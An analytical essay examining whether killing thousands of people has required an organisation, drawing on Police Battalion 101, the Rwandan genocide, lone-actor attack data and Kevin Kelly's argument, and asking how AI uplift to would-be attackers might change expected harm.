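# Whether Mass Violence Needs an Organisation, and What AI Changes

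## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Mass violence is the deliberate killing of many people, most of them civilians, in a single attack or campaign. From April to July 1994, government soldiers, militias and the civilians they recruited killed between 500,000 and a million people in Rwanda. Ted Kaczynski, a Harvard-educated mathematician who worked alone, killed three people with homemade bombs over seventeen years. Contrasts like this can suggest that large massacres have required armies and bureaucracies, while the people behind them have never lacked intelligence, so AI that makes intelligence more available should not make such massacres much more likely.

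The lesson may be right, but it conflates a claim about the past, a claim about what is possible and a prediction about AI. Evidence for the claim about the past supports the other two much less than it seems to.

### Who counts, and how many dead

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction or material help from others. An organisation is a set of people who divide work under some form of command, which covers a terrorist cell as well as a state. A small group is a few people who know and trust one another. It counts as an organisation if, for example, five members take orders from a sixth, but not if it is two friends acting as equals. The claim that mass violence takes an organisation therefore leaves the necessary size open. It could mean six people, whom a determined extremist can hope to find, or sixty thousand.

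The claim also needs to state a death toll, because the usual terms do not fix one and the answer may differ for hundreds, thousands and millions of deaths. The State Department and USAID's *Atrocity Assessment Framework* (2015), guidance for American officials, defines mass atrocities as "large-scale and deliberate attacks on civilians" and gives no number. A 2012 American statute defines a "mass killing" as three or more deaths in one incident, while the political scientist Benjamin Valentino requires at least 50,000 intentional deaths within five years. One person can therefore commit a mass killing under the statute, but there is no known case of one person doing so under Valentino's definition.

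Attacks of different sizes can be compared by deaths per perpetrator, the number killed divided by the number of people who took part, but the figure means little without a rule for who took part. In *Myth of the Lone Villain*, an essay posted on The Technium in 2012 and later revised to take account of AI, the technology writer Kevin Kelly divides the roughly 3,000 deaths of September 11, 2001 by the 19 hijackers and gets at most about 150 each. He notes that the ratio falls if the leaders and supporters behind them are included. For Hiroshima and Nagasaki, he divides 100,000 to 400,000 deaths by the 130,000 employees of the Manhattan Project and gets a ratio near one. These ratios follow different rules, because he counts the people who built the bomb but not those who built the airliners. Counting only the men aboard the two bombers would put the ratio for the atomic attacks in the thousands.

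### Three claims

The historical claim is that organisations have carried out nearly all past killings of thousands of people or more. The necessity claim is that killing on that scale requires an organisation and its resources. The AI inference is that AI that supplies intelligence adds little danger, because intelligence was not the scarce input.

Kelly's essay moves between the first two within a few paragraphs. He reports that he could not find a single person who had killed more than hundreds, which is a historical finding, and he also writes that "no solo genius can destroy mankind", which is a claim about necessity. (It is also a claim about a different scale. Killing everyone and killing five thousand people are very different tasks, and an argument that rules out the first may leave the second open.)

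A peaceful example shows why "has not" does not imply "cannot". In 1980, putting a text in front of a million readers within a day took a newspaper or a broadcaster, with reporters, printers, drivers and machinery. Anyone who accurately surveyed the previous two centuries would have found hardly any exceptions. But if they had concluded that reaching a million readers requires a staff, they would have been wrong within about thirty years, because by then one person with a phone could do it. Although that person still depends on thousands of engineers and technicians, none of them now has to know about the text or agree to it.

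Consent matters here because Kelly supports his case for necessity with a mechanism, which makes it stronger than induction alone. He argues that more powerful technologies take more people to build and operate, and that the more people an attacker must recruit, the more of them will object. If he is right, the historical pattern is no accident and should persist. But the mechanism holds only while the helpers must be people who understand what they are helping with. A supplier who fills an ordinary order provides no such check, and neither does a machine that will carry out any task it is given.

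A difference in motive, rather than ability, could also explain the pattern. Governments and armed movements have had reasons to kill thousands, but hardly any private individuals have wanted to, and even fewer have had both the desire and the training to try. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has made this point. If lone actors have rarely attempted killing on that scale, their failure to achieve it is weak evidence that they could not.

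International judges considered the same distinction when the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried Goran Jelisić over murders in the Bosnian town of Brčko. According to the International Crimes Database's case summary, *The Prosecutor v. Goran Jelisić*, the judges found too little proof of a wider plan to destroy the town's Muslims, and then asked whether Jelisić could have committed genocide by himself. They called this "theoretically possible", since a man might aim to exterminate a group without any organisation behind him, but they did not think the facts of his case fitted. The drafters of the International Criminal Court's rules later tried to exclude lone perpetrators by requiring "a manifest pattern of similar conduct", but they also allowed for conduct that could by itself bring about the destruction. A Case Matrix Network commentary reports a suggestion that this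 alternative might cover the use of a weapon of mass destruction.

The law of genocide shows only that people who thought hard about organised slaughter saw no contradiction in the idea of a lone perpetrator, and that the exception they had in mind concerned weapons. It is not evidence that one person can kill thousands, because the crime depends on intent and killing one victim can satisfy the element of killing.

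### What an attack uses

Whether the necessity claim holds depends on what organisations contribute. An act of mass violence uses six inputs:

- Hands do the physical work, from carrying and guarding to the killing itself.
- Command sets the aim, divides the work and keeps people at it.
- Materials are the weapons, money, premises and transport.
- Skill turns materials and a plan into something that works.
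- Secrecy keeps the police and the intended victims from finding out in time.
- The will to kill starts the attempt and carries it through.

An input is a bottleneck when its shortage stops an attempt even though the other inputs are available. The bottleneck can differ between actors. A state that has decided on a massacre already employs engineers and chemists, so extra intelligence would change little. A lone actor with money and the will to kill may lack the skills those employees provide. The historical record of states therefore does not show what individuals lacked. A brilliant bomber with few victims is evidence that intelligence was not sufficient in his case, but it could still be the bottleneck for someone else.

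Skill also includes more than intelligence. Part of it is tacit knowledge, the practical ability that people acquire by doing or by watching others, and that written instructions do not convey. This is one reason an attacker may not know how to do something even when the information is already on the internet.

The AI inference thus needs a further premise, that AI supplies only intelligence and none of the other inputs. But an AI agent, meaning a system that uses tools to carry out a many-step task with little human direction, can write the letters, keep the accounts and chase the suppliers. An attacker who once needed staff for those jobs has gained some hands, at least for desk work, and possibly some command as well. Some people still find the premise natural. A commenter on the forum post *What if superintelligence is just weak* says the underlying dispute is about how far intelligence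 translates into the ability to do useful work, and adds that being very clever and working very hard will not achieve things that are "implausibly difficult". That is a fair warning against treating intelligence as magic, but it does not show that AI supplies only intelligence.

In the revised text in The Technium, Kelly considers whether cheap superhuman AI might replace the hundreds of people a lone villain would otherwise need, and concedes that this "may be possible". He answers that society can use the same AI to identify and block the villain. That may be right, but it depends on defenders gaining at least as much from AI as attackers do. It also differs from his original argument, because the need for human helpers no longer protects anyone if AI can replace them.

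### Expected harm

The inputs differ in which part of the danger they affect, and a standard formula from risk assessment helps to keep the parts separate. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, apply it to catastrophic terrorism:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors try a catastrophic attack, the success rate is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and severity is how much harm a successful attempt causes. The same formula works for smaller attacks, as long as the scale stays fixed.

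The will to kill mainly affects the attempt rate. It also affects severity, because some attackers want to hit a symbolic target and others want to kill as many people as possible. Secrecy affects the success rate, and materials affect both the success rate and severity. Hands and command matter most for severity when people kill victims one at a time, because ten times as many killers can reach far more victims, and someone has to feed and direct them. Skill raises the success rate and can also raise the attempt rate, because people usually don't start a project they think is beyond them.

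The necessity claim is only about how severe an attack can be. It could be true, with no lone actor ever able to kill thousands, while AI still greatly increased the total deaths that lone actors cause. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that lone actors attempt twenty attacks each decade, one in twenty succeeds, and each success kills 200 people. The expected toll is 200 deaths a decade. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate, the expected toll rises to 800, although no single attack is any larger. Someone who says that AI "adds little danger" therefore has to specify whether that means few additional deaths in total or few additional attacks above some size.

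Kempkey and colleagues divide up the effect of AI help with planning in a similar way. They think it could make more people able to attempt an attack and improve the plans of those already motivated, partly because a chatbot can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informant. In the near term, they rate increases in both the attempt rate and the success rate as "a realistic possibility" and an increase in severity as "unlikely". For when AI agents improve, they raise their ratings to "likely or probable" for the attempt and success rates and "a realistic possibility" for severity.

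They also acknowledge the sceptic's best evidence, which is that barriers to implementation have historically dominated and that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks. A manual cannot help when something goes wrong, though, so the record of manuals is an imperfect guide to AI. Their ratings express confidence in the direction of a change but not in its size, so a "likely" increase in the success rate could be a hundredth or a factor of ten.

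The formula can mislead in two ways. First, its factors are not independent. If AI draws in less competent attackers, attempts may rise while the average success rate falls. Second, severity is an average, which one rare event can dominate. If ninety-nine successful attacks kill ten people each and the hundredth kills 100,000, the average is about 1,010, and the hundredth attack accounts for 99% of the deaths. Estimates of expected harm therefore have to include self-spreading weapons. These are pathogens or programs that multiply after release, so their effect is not proportional to the attacker's effort. They could matter a great deal even if attempts to use them almost always fail.

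### What would count against each claim

Because the historical claim says "nearly always", one case of a lone actor who killed thousands would weaken it, and several would refute it. Testing it requires data in which such cases could appear. The *UCDP One-sided Violence Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) sets out the rules for a much-used dataset from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, which covers attacks on civilians from 1989 to 2025. The dataset includes a killer only if it is a government or a "formally organized group" and caused at least 25 deaths in a year. A lone attacker who killed five thousand people would not appear. The political scientist Rudolph Rummel's count of what he called democide has a similar limit, because by his definition only government agents commit it. Organisations did all the killing in such data because the entry rules exclude everyone else, so a fair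 test has to compare these figures with separate records of individual attackers.

The Uppsala dataset uses a broad definition of "organized". A group counts as organized if it has announced a name and uses armed force, whether or not anyone in it gives orders. The dataset also leaves out extrajudicial killings in government custody, so it undercounts killings by states.

A single clear case of a person who killed thousands without direction or material help would refute the necessity claim. The next most damaging evidence would be a near miss, in which one person or a very small group had everything needed and failed through bad luck. A weapon that one person could obtain and use, and whose effect did not depend on the number of attackers, would also count against the claim, even if nobody had yet tried to use it. The absence of any counterexample supports the claim only to the extent that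 people have seriously tried to kill on that scale without help. If twenty competent, well-funded loners had all failed for lack of helpers, that would be strong evidence for the claim, but cases in which the attacker never aimed to kill more than a dozen people provide very little.

The AI inference has two premises that could be wrong. Its premise about the past is doubtful if attackers who had people, money and the will to kill failed for lack of skill, because skill was then a bottleneck that AI might relieve. Its premise about AI is doubtful if AI agents can do the work of an organisation's members, or find what an attacker needs without alerting anyone. Controlled trials can test part of this by measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI help than with the tools they would otherwise use. Trials that found no uplift among novices at practical work would support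 the inference, at least for the AI systems tested. So would a series of real plots in which the attackers used AI freely but still could not get the materials they needed. A large uplift in answering written questions would count against the inference only weakly, because a person can pass a written test and still fail at the practical work.

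## How states and militias have killed on a large scale

Governments and armed groups deliberately killed about 76,500 civilians in 2025, according to the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (Gunnarsson, 2026). That is the highest total since 1994, the year of the Rwandan genocide, and more than five times the total for 2024, a year for which Sollenberg and Öberg (2025) had already reported a sharp increase. Fighting between non-state groups such as drug cartels, which the program counts separately, killed about 14,500 people in 2025.

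States and non-state groups both kill civilians on this scale. The program's manager, Therese Pettersson, named Islamic State and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces among the non-state killers, and the governments of Syria and Tanzania among the states, in an interview for *Global violence reaches record levels due to war and attacks on civilians* (Fadel, 2026). *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) lists attacks on civilians in Sudan, particularly the massacre in the city of El Fasher, among the three main causes of the year's high death toll. The Rapid Support Forces had just captured El Fasher, so a non-state group probably killed the most civilians that year. But that group is still a large organisation with commanders, pay and vehicles, and it grew out of militias that Sudan's government had armed.

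So killing thousands of people does not require a government. Looking at what the organisation does helps show how much smaller or looser it could be.

### Finding and holding the victims

Anyone who wants to kill thousands of people with ordinary weapons has a lot to arrange, because people who learn that someone means to kill them run, hide, call for help or fight back. He has to know who the victims are and where they live, and then confine them or keep finding them as they scatter. He needs enough killers, and transport to bring killers and victims together. The killers need orders, which tell them when to start and make the killing look like a duty. Everyone involved also has to believe that nobody will arrest them for it.

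In *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961), the historian Raul Hilberg described how German state officials first defined who counted as a Jew, then took those people's property, then concentrated them in a few places, and finally killed them. Each stage made the next one easier. A legal definition let clerks draw up registers. People who had lost their savings and jobs had little money to flee or to pay someone to hide them. By the time the killing began in occupied Poland, most of the victims were living in ghettos, and German decrees threatened death to any Jew who left without permission.

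Hilberg found no special ministry and no separate budget for the destruction of the Jews. Existing offices did the work alongside their other business. His best-known example is the German state railway, which charged the security police for deportation trains much as it charged any other large party. It billed a one-way fare for each passenger, with a group discount and half price for young children. Railway planners fitted the trains into a timetable already full of military traffic.

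The German state could use the labour of a huge number of people while asking only a small fraction of them to kill. A railway planner, for example, did not have to agree to kill anyone, only to schedule trains as he did every day. Many railwaymen knew or guessed where the passengers were going, so ignorance explains only part of their cooperation. This complicates Kevin Kelly's argument that a plot which needs many helpers will meet many objectors.

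### Reserve Police Battalion 101

The historian Christopher Browning (1991) studied some of the men in that small fraction. He describes Reserve Police Battalion 101, from Hamburg, as a unit of civilian draftees whom the army considered too old for the front. Its commander, Wilhelm Trapp, was a 53-year-old career policeman whose men called him "Papa Trapp". Much more is known about this battalion than about most such units because West German investigators questioned 210 of its former members in the 1960s and early 1970s.

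The Holocaust Historical Society's *German Police Battalion 101* recounts that Trapp received instructions for the Polish village of Józefów in early July 1942. His men were to send Jewish men of working age to labour camps and shoot the women, children, elderly and sick. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum, summarising Browning's findings, reports that by nightfall the battalion had rounded up the village's 1,800 Jews, picked out several hundred men for labour and shot about 1,500 people. Over sixteen months, beginning at Józefów, its members took part in shooting at least 38,000 Jews and deporting another 45,000 to the gas chambers of Treblinka, a killing centre in occupied Poland.

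The unit had fewer than 500 men, so its deaths per perpetrator depend heavily on what one counts:

- On the day at Józefów, about 3 victims for each man.
- For all the shootings over sixteen months, at least 76.
- With the deportations included, at least 166.

The last figure includes deaths that also required train crews and the staff of Treblinka, but it divides those deaths among the policemen alone. Counting the other participants would lower the ratio. Even the figure of 76 overstates what the battalion did on its own, because other units took part in some of the same shootings.

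The number rose from 3 to 76 mainly because the state kept bringing the men to people who could not get away. Skill and weapons explain little of the rise, since these were the same middle-aged reservists and they had rifles at the start. Most of the 38,000 died in the final operation, in November 1943, which the Germans called *Erntefest* ("harvest festival"). The victims were prisoners in labour camps, and the battalion was one of several units that the SS assembled to kill them.

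If the same 500 men had acted on their own, with the same rifles, in a country whose government wanted to protect the victims, they might well have killed hundreds of people in the first village. But the people in the next village would then have fled, and police or soldiers would have come looking for the killers. The men would also have had no ghettos where victims were already confined and no trains to deport them. In the Lublin district in 1942, the battalion was itself a police unit, so nobody was coming to stop it.

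The battalion also had more men than it needed. Browning (2024) estimates in *Ordinary Men*, an extract from his book on the battalion, that perhaps 10 per cent of the men, and certainly no more than 20 per cent, did not become killers. Even at 20 per cent, about 400 men were left to do the shooting, and the Germans had two more police battalions in the district.

The protection from punishment outlasted the government that gave it. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *Nazi Perpetrators*, only four members of the battalion faced legal consequences in the years just after the war, when a Polish court tried them for killing 78 Poles. Hamburg prosecutors did not begin investigating the whole unit until 1962. They put fourteen men on trial in 1967, and five received prison terms of five to eight years, which appeals later shortened.

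### Rwanda in 1994

The killers in Rwanda mostly used tools that people already had at home, and there were no death camps. Most Rwandans were Hutu, and around a tenth were Tutsi. After someone shot down President Juvénal Habyarimana's plane on April 6, 1994, Hutu extremists took over the government and set out to exterminate the Tutsi. A Rwandan government study attributes about 38 per cent of the deaths to machetes, 17 per cent to clubs and 15 per cent to firearms. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, warns that nobody can verify those figures.

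The new government also inherited an unusually dense administration. Rwanda had 11 prefectures, which contained 145 communes, about 1,510 sectors and about 6,300 cellules, the smallest unit. The average cellule had about a thousand inhabitants, and officials at every level could pass orders down and summon residents. Before the genocide, they had used the same system to organise compulsory communal labour.

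Earlier estimates of how many people took part in the Rwandan genocide ranged from tens of thousands to three million, and the highest figure would have included essentially every Hutu adult. Scott Straus, a political scientist, tried to produce a better estimate from the size of individual attacks. He defined a perpetrator as anyone who took part in an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian, even if they did not strike a blow. He did not count people who only looted or only stood guard on night patrols.

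In 2002 he interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons, chosen at random where he could from those who had confessed and already been sentenced. They had less reason to lie than prisoners awaiting trial, and he thought they had little reason to lie about group size if he didn't ask for names. He asked how many people had been in the attack and how many cellules they had come from. The average was 22 attackers per cellule, and only one prisoner said he had attacked alone.

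Straus then multiplied his figure per cellule by 5,852, because he thought genocide had occurred in 133 communes with an average of 44 cellules each. This gave about 129,000 attackers. Different people joined on different days, so he raised the number per cellule to between 30 and 35 for the whole period. He added 10,000 for soldiers and other armed forces, and subtracted a little for places with few Tutsi or an early rebel victory. His final range was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14 to 17 per cent of adult Hutu men.

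The step from 22 to between 30 and 35 is the weakest part of this estimate, since it rests on his judgement from fieldwork and adds at least 47,000 people. But Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell (2023) later got a fairly close figure from completely different data. In *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda*, they matched the records of about 1.6 million trials in the *gacaca* courts, the community courts that Rwanda set up to try genocide suspects. They estimate that the courts found between 229,000 and 234,000 people guilty of a violent offence. Including people guilty only of property crimes, the total is between 847,000 and 888,000.

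Assuming 200,000 perpetrators, the Rwandan genocide had 2.5 deaths per perpetrator if 500,000 people died, the low end of the usual range, and 5 if a million died. If looters count as participants, the lower death toll gives a ratio below one. The genocide killed people faster than almost any other, yet its ratio was far lower than that of a battalion of middle-aged reservists. This is a reason to be cautious about using the ratio to measure how dangerous a person is.

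Individual killers also differed widely from the average. Human Rights Watch describes soldiers with machine guns who may each have killed dozens or hundreds of people, and groups with clubs who together killed one. Straus's prisoners admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. As an illustration, he applied that rate to 180,000 ordinary civilians, who would then account for about a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The remaining 20,000 perpetrators, who were soldiers, militiamen and especially zealous killers, would account for the other three quarters, or about 19 deaths each.

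Straus says the exact numbers are probably wrong, and ordinary civilians' share of the deaths is quite sensitive to them. The prisoners had obvious reasons to understate how many people they had killed. If the true average was 1.4 rather than 0.7, ordinary civilians account for half the deaths. If 0.7 is right but the death toll was 800,000, they account for about 16 per cent. In the court records, 11 per cent of the violent offenders committed 25 per cent of the violent crimes, which is less lopsided than his illustration. But the records count crimes rather than deaths, so a man who threw a grenade into a crowded church may not look much worse in them than a man who took part in a single beating.

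### Did the radio recruit the killers?

If a broadcast could turn ordinary people into killers, a person with a transmitter might not need much of an organisation. Rwanda is the best-studied case. Hutu extremists founded the station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) in 1993. During the genocide, it called for the extermination of the Tutsi and sometimes told listeners where to find particular people.

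The difficulty in measuring its effect is that the founders probably put their transmitters where they expected a receptive audience. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, got around this by using Rwanda's hills. Two villages in the same commune can be equally far from a transmitter and have very different reception, because a hilltop happens to block the signal to one of them. The economist used transmitter data and a terrain model to predict what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station, and compared this with the number of people whom the *gacaca* courts later prosecuted for violence there. In simplified form, he estimated:

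log(prosecutions in a village) = β × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect + error

The controls include the village's altitude and its distance from the transmitter. The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune. The coefficient β measures the extra violence associated with reception.

He found β to be about 0.5, which implies that going from no reception to full reception raised prosecutions by 62 to 69 per cent. Few villages had close to full reception, and a more typical difference in coverage (one standard deviation) raised prosecutions by 12 to 13 per cent. Reception of Radio Rwanda, a second station with much less extreme content, had no detectable effect, so the result does not seem to come from access to radio in general. Militia violence also rose in villages near those with good reception. Altogether, he attributed about 51,000 prosecutions,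 or roughly 10 per cent of the total, to RTLM.

Later researchers have disputed this. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) argues that a village's reception is a poor guide to who listened. Rwandans carried portable radios to work, often on hillsides where the signal was better, and heard the news in bars or from neighbours. One militiaman spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then climbed down to tell people what he had heard. Danning also tested whether reception helps to predict violence in villages that were not used to fit the model. Given two villages, the full model correctly picked the more violent one 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.5 per cent without the radio variable.

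Neither point refutes Yanagizawa-Drott's finding of an effect. Random errors in measuring who listened would normally make the estimated effect too small, so they can't easily explain the finding. Systematic errors could, for instance if the terrain that weakens a signal also affects where people build their houses. And a factor responsible for a tenth of the violence might improve predictions very little when villages differ in so many other ways.

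*How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton, 2024) uses measures of radio coverage and participation that the researchers consider more accurate than earlier ones. They found that violence was more likely to start immediately in areas with RTLM coverage, but found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part. They suggest that the broadcasts helped create a critical mass of people who started the killing locally. On current evidence, the radio seems more likely to have affected when the killing began than to have recruited tens of thousands of killers.

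Studies of individual communities suggest that recruitment happened mostly in person. Danning cites research on the commune of Maraba, where the killing started only nearly two weeks after Habyarimana's death, the day after the country's new president visited. Within four days, most of the local Tutsi were dead.

Even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right, a lone broadcaster could not have reproduced the effect by reading the same script. Part of RTLM's message was that the government wanted the killing and would not punish anyone who joined in. Listeners had good reason to believe this because the station spoke for the government. They also knew that soldiers and militias were killing Hutus who opposed the campaign. The promise of impunity lasted only until Tutsi-led rebels defeated the regime in July 1994. By 2000, the new government was holding more than 109,000 people on genocide charges.

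### What money could have bought

These killers used some material resources, which a person can in principle buy or steal. They also used organisational resources, which existed only because large numbers of people followed someone's instructions. A register of Jews is of little use without officials to update it and police to act on it. A roadblock works because travellers stop at it and armed men will chase those who don't.

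Materials were a minor constraint in both cases. Machetes were farm tools in Rwanda, and if access to them had been the main constraint, massacres would have been common long before 1994. The reservists from Hamburg had ordinary infantry weapons. Better materials did make a difference in some places. A soldier with a gun could kill many more people than a farmer with a club, and the German camps needed gas chambers and trains. But a private person who could afford to give 500 men the same equipment as Trapp's battalion would still have lacked nearly everything that made the battalion so deadly.

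This limits what we can learn about individuals from Poland and Rwanda. The two cases are strong evidence that killing thousands of people with hand-held weapons takes an organisation, mainly because someone has to stop the victims from escaping and other people from rescuing them. A weapon that reaches people where they already are would remove much of that work, and neither case is evidence of how many people it would take to use one.

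### How many people have to take part

Scholars disagree about whether mass killing needs broad public participation. The economist Rogall links the speed and scale of the Rwandan genocide to the ordinary civilians who joined in. In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino, who sets the threshold for mass killing at 50,000 deaths, argued that a small group of leaders usually chooses it as a means to a political or military end. He thought they could carry it out with a fairly modest armed force as long as the rest of the public stayed passive.

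These views lead to different predictions. If mass killing requires broad participation, the death toll should depend heavily on how many civilians join, and a government that fails to persuade its people should be unable to kill very many. Deep hatred between groups should be a good warning sign, because it makes persuasion easier. If Valentino is right, a small share of the perpetrators should do most of the killing, and public hatred should be a poor predictor of where it happens, since many societies have such hatred but no massacres. Removing the leaders or defeating their armed force should then stop the killing, even if public attitudes stay the same.

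Battalion 101 fits Valentino's account well. Rwanda is the hardest case for him, because about one in six adult Hutu men took part in an attack. Even there, most did not, and in Straus's illustration a tenth of the perpetrators did three quarters of the killing. In later work, which Danning quotes, Straus wrote that elites need only "popular compliance", by which he meant that citizens do not mobilise to resist. The end of the genocide also fits Valentino's account, since the killing stopped when the rebels won the war, and Hutu attitudes towards Tutsi were unlikely to have improved by July.

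The two views may be less opposed than they look, because participation can mean finding victims as well as killing them. Straus found that in Rwanda, the massacres at churches, schools and government buildings, where Tutsi had gathered in large numbers, often involved soldiers or militiamen with firearms, who could each kill many people. He also found that in the villages and fields, groups of civilians went from house to house and searched the woods and marshes. Most members of those groups may never have killed anyone, but they supplied local knowledge and enough people to search widely. In Poland, German officials had done much of the searching in advance, through registers and ghettos.

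If this is right, the number of people needed to carry out a mass killing depends largely on whether the victims are already captive. A few hundred armed men can kill tens of thousands of captives, but to kill people scattered among their neighbours, they need either the neighbours' help or much more time. This would explain why the killing in Rwanda took so many more people per death than the killing in the Lublin district, although two cases are not many to base a rule on. The count of Trapp's men also leaves out Germany's many other helpers.

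Valentino's account also weakens Kelly's hope that objectors will stop large plots. Even a tyrant needs helpers, as Hannah Arendt observed, but he does not need everyone. The 20,000 hard-core killers in Straus's illustration would have been fewer than one in a hundred adult Hutus. A government can find that many in its army and in party militias, where willing people have already gathered, and it can leave out those who would object. Their disapproval makes no difference unless they hide victims, warn them or fight. A private plotter who approaches the wrong person, however, risks being reported to the police.

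## How many people a single attacker has killed

An attacker who fears that a recruit will report him can try to act alone. Kevin Kelly thinks such a person can kill a few hundred people at most. He thinks this limit is no higher today than it was 200 or 2,000 years ago, and states this as a theorem in The Technium: "The power of an individual to kill others has not increased over time."

To check his hunch, Kelly asked weapons experts how many enemies one person could kill alone. Their answers stayed in the hundreds, both for old methods such as fire and for new ones such as drones. He also consulted a long online list of rampage killers and reports that none had killed more than 100 people. His search was not systematic. In what appears to be an earlier version of the essay, also in The Technium, he admits that he had not gone through news reports of mass murders and asks readers to tell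 him of any case in which one person killed thousands.

Kelly writes that people could invent a weapon with which anyone could kill thousands, but that the engineering is very difficult and social pressure against financing and building one has prevented it. His theorem is therefore largely a claim about how well societies keep such weapons away from individuals. For most of the last 2,000 years no such weapon existed, so the long record is a poor guide to how well societies do this.

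### The deadliest attacks

The following are among the deadliest attacks in which one person did the killing. The tolls leave out the attackers themselves.

| Type | Attack | Killed | Help from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooting | Las Vegas, 2017 | 60 | None known |
| Bombing and shooting | Oslo and Utøya, Norway, 2011 | 77 | None known |
| Vehicle | Nice, France, 2016 | 86 | A court later convicted eight people in connection with the attack |
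| Bombing | Shijiazhuang, China, 2001 | 108 | Illegal dealers sold the bomber explosives |
| Bombing | Oklahoma City, 1995 | 168 | An accomplice helped prepare the bomb |
| Airliner crash | Germanwings Flight 9525, 2015 | 149 | None known |
| Airliner crash | EgyptAir Flight 990, 1999 | 216 | None known; Egypt denies that the crash was deliberate |
| Arson | Daegu subway, South Korea, 2003 | 192 | None known |

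These cases support Kelly's order of magnitude. The limit of 100 that he took from the list is too low, but none of these attackers came close to killing a thousand people. Some cases that don't fit the table also involved more than 100 deaths but far fewer than a thousand. Brazilian authorities blamed three men for a fire that killed 503 people at a circus in Niterói in 1961. The English family doctor Harold Shipman murdered at least 215 of his patients, one at a time, over more than twenty years.

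Attacks like these are also extremely rare. For HSToday's *Lone-Actor Terrorism*, Mahmut Cengiz and Kutluer Karademir compiled 923 attacks between 2010 and 2024 by people who held a terrorist ideology and took no orders from any organisation. About half were in Israel and the Palestinian territories. Just over a quarter of the 923 killed anyone, and the total was roughly 940 deaths, an average of about one per attack. The data should include the Norway and Nice attacks, and if they do, those two account for about a sixth of the deaths.

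### What the toll depends on

The attackers' abilities explain little of the difference between a typical attack and the ones in the table. The man who set fire to the Daegu subway was a 56-year-old unemployed former taxi driver, partly paralysed by a stroke. He killed 192 people because he started the fire on a train full of passengers and a second train, whose arrival he had not planned, stopped at the same station and caught fire too. Many of the dead were on the second train.

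Deliberate airliner crashes are an even clearer comparison, because the pilots had similar training and did much the same thing. A Royal Air Maroc pilot killed 43 other people in 1994, the Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 in 2015, and the EgyptAir co-pilot killed 216, if American investigators are right about that crash. Everyone on board died in each case, so the toll depended on how many people the airline had put on the plane.

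Most pilots who kill themselves by crashing are alone in a small aircraft, and they rarely kill anyone else. In June 2026, a pilot crashed a light aircraft into Beijing's tallest skyscraper, injuring 13 people on the ground but killing only himself. He could fly about as well as many people who have done far more harm, but his aircraft was small and nearly empty.

Cengiz and Karademir found a similar pattern among terrorists. The type of weapon strongly predicted how deadly an attack was, while the attacker's age had no significant link with the number of casualties. Age is a crude measure of ability, and a more capable person might get a better weapon. But knives were the most common weapon, and many knife attacks injured nobody seriously.

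An individual can kill thousands by hand if an organisation brings him the victims. Historians usually say that Vasily Blokhin, the chief executioner of Stalin's secret police, personally shot several thousand Polish prisoners in the spring of 1940. He was far from a lone actor, since the Soviet state had captured the prisoners, held them and delivered them to him. But his case rules out the explanation that lone attackers kill so few people because one person physically cannot kill more.

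This fits poorly with Kelly's theorem. If the toll depends on the crowds and machines other people have assembled, one person's power to kill should grow as those crowds and machines do. No Roman could have killed 216 people by crashing an aircraft into the sea. But he could have set fire to a crowded building, and fire caused the largest undisputed toll in the table as well as the circus deaths in Niterói. There are no good records of lone killers from 2,000 years ago, or even from 200 years ago, so nobody can measure the trend directly.

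Kelly's better argument is that societies notice these dangers and reduce them. After the Daegu fire, for example, South Korea refitted its subway cars with fire-resistant materials. If each disaster leads to changes like this, the same attack becomes harder to repeat, and the maximum death toll from a single attacker might stay roughly level even as machines become more powerful. But even if precautions have kept pace with new dangers so far, they may not in future.

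### Ted Kaczynski

Ted Kaczynski is the natural test case for what a highly intelligent attacker can do without an organisation. He entered Harvard at 16, took a doctorate in mathematics at the University of Michigan, and became an assistant professor at Berkeley at 25. He resigned two years later and in 1971 moved to a cabin in Montana without electricity or running water. Between 1978 and 1995, he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which injured 23 people and killed three, compared with the 192 people killed by the former taxi driver in Daegu in one morning.

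Kaczynski's intelligence may have helped him stay hidden. The FBI did not identify him until 1996, after newspapers printed his manifesto and his brother recognised the ideas and the writing. But it did not quickly make him an effective bomber. He had no teacher and hardly any money, and his bombs killed no one for the first seven years.

That is fair evidence that a very clever person can work at killing for years and achieve little. It is much weaker evidence about how many people he could have killed, because he usually targeted individuals, such as a professor or an executive. The main exception was in 1979, when one of his bombs caught fire in the hold of an airliner but failed to explode, and the plane landed safely. If the bomb had worked, he would have killed dozens of people at once without being any cleverer or having any help.

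Although he was intelligent, his lack of technical skill was the bottleneck in that attempt. An expert adviser might have helped him, whereas another ten IQ points would not have, but we can't tell from his case whether advice could have replaced those seven years of practice.

### Deaths divided by people

Kelly suspects that his theorem also applies to teams. He says that even the September 11 hijackers, who had turned a plane into a bomb, "did not achieve a higher kill/killer ratio". If he means that a lone attacker can match their ratio of about 150 deaths per hijacker, he is right. The circus fire in Niterói killed slightly more, at 168 for each of the three men blamed for it. But by his own figures, the hijackers' ratio was at least 50 times that of the atomic bombs, which is hard to reconcile with a constant ratio.

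The number of people killed per attacker can change by a factor of thousands depending on who counts as an attacker. American intelligence estimated that 10,000 to 20,000 people trained in camps that Osama bin Laden supported between 1996 and the September 11 attacks. The usual estimates are that the bombing of Hiroshima killed 70,000 to 140,000 people by the end of 1945. The plane that dropped the bomb, the *Enola Gay*, had a crew of 12.

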